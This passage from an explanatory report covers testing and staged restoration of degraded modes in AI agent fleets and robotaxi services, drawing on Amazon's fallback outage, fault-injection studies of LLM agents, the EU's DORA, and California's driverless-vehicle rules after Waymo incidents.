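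The operator can compare these costs with the harm each stage might prevent. The original fault cost $48,000 before anyone noticed it. Checking 299 drafts would almost certainly reveal the same fault if it were still there, so the first stage is worth its $1,500 if there is more than about a 3% chance that the repair failed.

The second and third stages together cost $4,250 and protect against faults that don't show up in drafts. With the limit of three wrong payments, such a fault would cost about $6,000 instead of $48,000, so the stages are worthwhile if the probability of one is above roughly 10%. That estimate may be too pessimistic for a well-understood repair, and the operator could then shorten the stages. For actions that could injure somebody, a much smaller probability would justify the full schedule.

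Slow restoration also keeps people doing unfamiliar work by hand, where they make more errors, and gives impatient staff a reason to bypass the restrictions. *Clawed and Dangerous* recommends that companies specify how they will recover when they deploy their agents, instead of improvising after an incident. If the stages and limits are already written down, a manager who wants to skip one has to explain which of its assumptions no longer holds.

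## Testing degraded modes before they are needed

A degraded mode that staff have documented but never used may fail the first time they need it, so some engineers avoid such modes. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* explains why Amazon almost never uses fallback, which it defines as using a different mechanism to get the same result when the usual one fails.

### The objection to fallback modes

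Around 2001, a fallback caused a major outage of Amazon's retail website. The site had begun to show a shipping speed for every product, and some pages listed 25 products or more. The database that held the speeds couldn't handle that many queries, so engineers gave each web server a cache, a local store of recent answers. If a server's cache failed, its fallback was to query the database directly.

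This fallback worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. Every server then queried the database, which locked up and took the whole website down. Amazon's warehouses used the same database, so they also stopped worldwide. Without the fallback, the website would only have failed to show shipping speeds.

AWS argues that defects in a fallback can stay hidden for years because it rarely runs, and by then the engineers who wrote it may have forgotten how it works. It is hard to test because engineers can't easily recreate the conditions of a real failure. The fallback may also add load to other systems when they can least handle it. Amazon has usually gained more by making the normal path more reliable.

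The objection applies strongly to a substitute model and to manual work, since both are meant to produce the usual result in another way. AWS accepts that some manual fallbacks are unavoidable. When an airport's display boards fail, staff have to write flight times on whiteboards, which are hard to read and keep up to date. The objection is weaker for modes in which agents only do less. An agent that saves a payment as a held draft sends no extra queries to another system, although the drafts still pile up.

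When a fallback is essential, AWS's approach is to use it in production as often as possible. A company could send a small share of its ordinary work to the backup model every day. In the example fleet, if a different 50 of the 1,000 agents spend an hour in draft-only mode each day, they hold about 30 payments a day, and every agent has used the mode within 20 working days.

The degraded mode should also depend on fewer things than the normal one. If a language model has to write a note on each held payment, the mode fails when the model does. Saving just the invoice number and amount avoids this because it needs no model. AWS follows a similar principle by sending its servers credentials in advance, which last for many hours, so the servers keep working if the service that supplies the credentials fails. For agents, though, such long-lived credentials would also delay a deliberate stop.

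### Why testing one agent at a time is not enough

Testing servers separately would not have revealed Amazon's problem. AWS notes that even a simulated cache failure would not have exposed it, because the database locked up only when many machines failed together.

A small test of a review team can be misleading in the same way. During the two-hour fault in the example fleet, each agent raises about 1.2 extra exceptions an hour. The reviewers can handle 100 extra exceptions an hour, so they can keep up if the fault affects no more than about 83 agents. A test on 80 agents would go smoothly, but the same fault in all 1,000 would leave 2,200 exceptions waiting for review after two hours.

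Testing agents one at a time can't show whether they fail together. Suppose every agent in two fleets fails in 1% of hours. In one fleet the failures are independent, and in the other all the agents fail in the same hours. An engineer who tests a single agent each hour will see a failure in about 1% of tests in both fleets. To tell the fleets apart, the engineer has to test many agents in the same hour or deliberately break something they share.

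*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists faults to test, and most of them, such as a crash or a late answer, begin with one agent. When two agents agree on a wrong answer, the expected result is that a majority vote or an independent critic catches the mistake. A corrupted data feed would be a harder test, because the voters and the critic may all have read it.

### A programme of five tests

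An operator can start with cheap tests and move to more disruptive ones after each pass. These measures and pass marks are suggestions for the example fleet:

| Test | What to measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Time to decide on a response; steps that nobody present can carry out | Decision within five minutes; no such steps |
| Fault injection on 20 agents | Time to stop; actions repeated, unrecorded or unresolved | No new payment after two minutes; no such actions in 300 interruptions |
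| Simulated burst | Time to detect; longest wait for a real case | Alarm within ten minutes; no wait over 15 minutes |
| Timed manual shift | Tasks finished an hour; errors; late urgent tasks | Every urgent task correct and on time |
| Full restoration | Wrong restorations; tasks done twice; size of the queue | None of 30 faulty agents restored; no duplicates; fewer than 100 cases waiting |

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle an incident talk through an invented one without touching the live system. They might start with the corrupted supplier feed and learn ten minutes later that the login service has also failed. SFMTA notes that planners often base these exercises on reviews of real events. A robotaxi company could use the Wuhan stoppage, but no cause has been published, so planners would have to guess at much of the scenario.

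Talking through a procedure can't prove that the controls work. Fault injection means causing a fault deliberately and watching what happens. It is useful because many faults are too rare or too dangerous to wait for, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out. When engineers inject faults into working systems, they call it chaos engineering. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which applies chaos engineering to language-model agents, traces it to Netflix's Simian Army, a set of programs that caused failures in the company's own systems. Engineers can also use a test copy of the payment system, so that no real money moves. The software described in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can disturb agents' messages, model calls and tool calls. It saves matching records of runs with and without the fault, which engineers must compare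 themselves.

An agent can finish a run without completing its task well, so finishing is a poor pass mark. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, tested two open models with faults modelled on problems reported in 1,774 public tool projects. The agents still finished 88% to 97% of their runs, depending on the model and the software around it, but their average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of ten. The larger model kept no more of its normal score, proportionally, than the smaller one. A language model did the scoring, and stronger agents might lose less. In 55 of the 450 runs with fault injection switched on, no fault occurred, in some cases because the agent never called a tool. Engineers should therefore check the logs for the planned fault before they count a run as a pass.

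Besides counting double payments, a test also needs to check whether the system's records show which actions took effect. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested a system that changed records in a small database while the software crashed, lost replies or received the same request twice. In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, each of the simpler versions repeated 117 actions, while the version with every safeguard repeated none. Two incomplete versions would also have passed a test that looked only for repeats, despite other failures. Without the group of safeguards that kept a ledger of actions, an action took effect in all 170 relevant trials without being recorded as complete. With the ledger but no check of the database after a crash, the outcomes of all 100 actions interrupted after taking effect stayed unknown.

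The complete version also ran at about a seventh of the speed of the simplest one. When Xu made it fail to save its evidence, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved, because it marks an action as finished only with that evidence. An operator that adds such safeguards therefore has to also test what happens when the safeguards fail.

Twenty faulty agents add only about two exceptions every five minutes, too few to set off the fleet's alarm. To test detection, software can instead add 100 invented cases to the real review queue every five minutes. Reviewers know that a drill may come but not when. The invented cases carry a hidden label so that no system acts on them and the person running the drill can remove them all at once if a real emergency begins.

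Staff then have to notice the alarm, work out what the new cases share and take them out of the queue. If they do this within 20 minutes, no real case should wait more than about 15 minutes. Real cases that arrive about five minutes into the burst wait longest, because reviewers are still working through the queue ahead of them when staff remove the invented ones. The drill should also include some invented requests that reviewers ought to refuse, to measure how many they approve by mistake.

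For the manual shift, the operator can pause 100 agents and give their work to two reviewers. The other 18 reviewers are no busier than usual, because they serve the remaining 900 agents at the fleet's normal ratio of 50 agents to one person. The paused agents would have taken 600 actions an hour, about six of them urgent. Two people can finish eight tasks an hour at 15 minutes each, but only six at 20 minutes each, which leaves no spare capacity for a busy hour. A colleague should check the finished tasks, because a shift with many errors fails the test even if it was fast. At least one manual shift should be on a busy day.

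When the shift ends, staff restore the 100 agents in the planned stages. A restoration is wrong if an agent regains a permission while it is still faulty. To test for this, the organiser secretly leaves faults in 30 of the agents and disconnects those 30 from real payments. If the checks catch each faulty agent 90% of the time, they have a 35% chance of catching every one in a test with 10 faulty agents, but only a 4% chance in a test with 30. The 30 agents need different faults, because a check may catch or miss every agent with the same fault.

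Only a test on the whole fleet can show whether 1,000 agents can sign in again at the same time. Reviewers would later need about three hours of their spare capacity to handle the exceptions from an hour of postponed work, so the operator should run this test on a quiet day.

### Binding duties

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires all but the smallest financial firms to test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. They must also test their continuity and recovery plans every year, and again after substantial changes to those systems. The tests have to include cyberattacks and switches to backup equipment. Before signing a contract for a critical function, a firm also has to consider whether it would depend too heavily on one supplier or on several closely connected ones. The Act has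 no special rules for AI agents, but a bank's payment agents would probably fall under it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. Each year, companies must update their plans for dealing with emergency crews, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). From 1 July 2026, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires companies running commercial services to certify that staff who know a vehicle's situation will answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. These companies must also direct their fleets to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's message, and train police and firefighters to use any override system in their cars.

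A certificate is weaker evidence than a drill. Waymo kept dispatchers on hold during the San Francisco blackout, and a company could do the same in another emergency even if it had answered a single test call within 30 seconds. On 4 July 2026, three days after the new duties took effect, Waymo cars contributed to severe congestion around the city's fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes a letter from Mayor Lurie saying that the manual overrides reportedly "did not work as designed". Lurie asked for proof that the companies' systems could handle large incidents.

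The DMV can also restrict part of a service. In November 2026, it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). Waymo had already suspended its freeway service and could continue on other streets. To have such a restriction lifted, a company must submit data to the DMV on how it has dealt with the problem. The operator of a fleet of AI agents should similarly require evidence of a repair before restoring a permission.

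### Proposals and advice

In February 2026, San Francisco's transportation agency, SFMTA, asked state regulators to go beyond these rules and require emergency plans suited to the size of each company's driverless fleet, updated as the fleet or its service area grows. Companies would have to test the plans with public agencies in tabletop exercises and, if an agency requests it, on the road. In April, the CPUC, California's utilities commission, agreed to consider extra safety protocols and reporting, but that decision did not itself require any company to hold an exercise.

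A California bill, SB 1246, would limit how many vehicles one remote operator may monitor, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. It would also require most obstructions to be cleared within five minutes if the car can drive, or 30 if staff or a tow truck have to come, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Conklin (2026) reported in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that the bill was awaiting a vote in the State Assembly on 19 August 2026. A fixed staffing ratio would help most on ordinary days, since even twice as many reviewers would fall behind in a burst like the example fleet's.

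Congressman Kevin Mullin announced a federal proposal on 28 July 2026 (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*). PolicySoup's *H.R. 10033 (119th)* records its introduction on 3 August and referral to committee. The *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would set the same limits of 30 seconds and two minutes as California's rules. It would also require companies to write guides explaining how emergency crews can contact, move or disable a vehicle, and to give them to local agencies and the Secretary of Transportation, who would publish them. The bill does not require exercises, and its standards do not vary with fleet size.

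Federal regulators have so far relied on giving advice. On 8 July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration wrote to developers about driverless vehicles that had interfered with emergency crews. Fischer (2026) notes in *Green Lights and Red Flags* that the agency asked the developers to propose solutions but set no performance standard in the letter. The agency has since begun revising its guidance, including the parts on remote assistance and emergency crews.

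Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises companies to test agents together as well as individually, and to introduce them gradually.

### Operators' objections

Companies object to some duties as too burdensome. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records complaints that operators of heavy driverless vehicles would have to list every route and local road they used, and that this would get harder as their services grew. The DMV dropped that requirement. It also stopped requiring a report each time a test vehicle left autonomous mode, and now asks about failures that affect driving. The industry does not oppose the rules as a whole, and its association told CBS News that they offered a "clear, workable path".

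The cost of testing depends on the kind of agent. In the example fleet, the simulated burst takes about seven hours of staff time, or $270, and an eight-hour manual shift for two people costs $640. The corrupted supplier feed cost $48,000 in two hours. These figures exclude the cost of building the tests and delaying tasks, but regular drills would probably still be worthwhile. An exercise on public roads is far more expensive because it needs vehicles, emergency crews and perhaps closed streets, which is a good reason to run most exercises as tabletop discussions or simulations and require only a few on the road.

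Whether these reports should be confidential is harder to settle. Waymo claimed confidential treatment for its detailed reports on the blackout, so San Francisco could not see where each car had stopped or for how long. Such records could help a competitor, and a report on a failed drill could show an attacker how to stop a fleet. The city's transportation agency, SFMTA, argues that the cars stopped on public roads and that the city can't plan for the next emergency without the details. It wants an early decision because ride-hailing companies have litigated similar claims for more than a decade. Regulators could give emergency agencies the full records in confidence and publish only totals and test results, but then outside researchers couldn't check what was published.

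Restrictions on a service also disrupt the people who use it. After 4 July, some residents wanted driverless cars kept away from large events. Smith told ABC7 that this might work briefly in some situations but not permanently, because people such as hospital technicians and night cleaners still have to travel. Waymo said it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events and would keep working with city agencies. An exercise before such an event would inconvenience fewer people than a ban and could show whether the overrides worked while there was still time to fix them.
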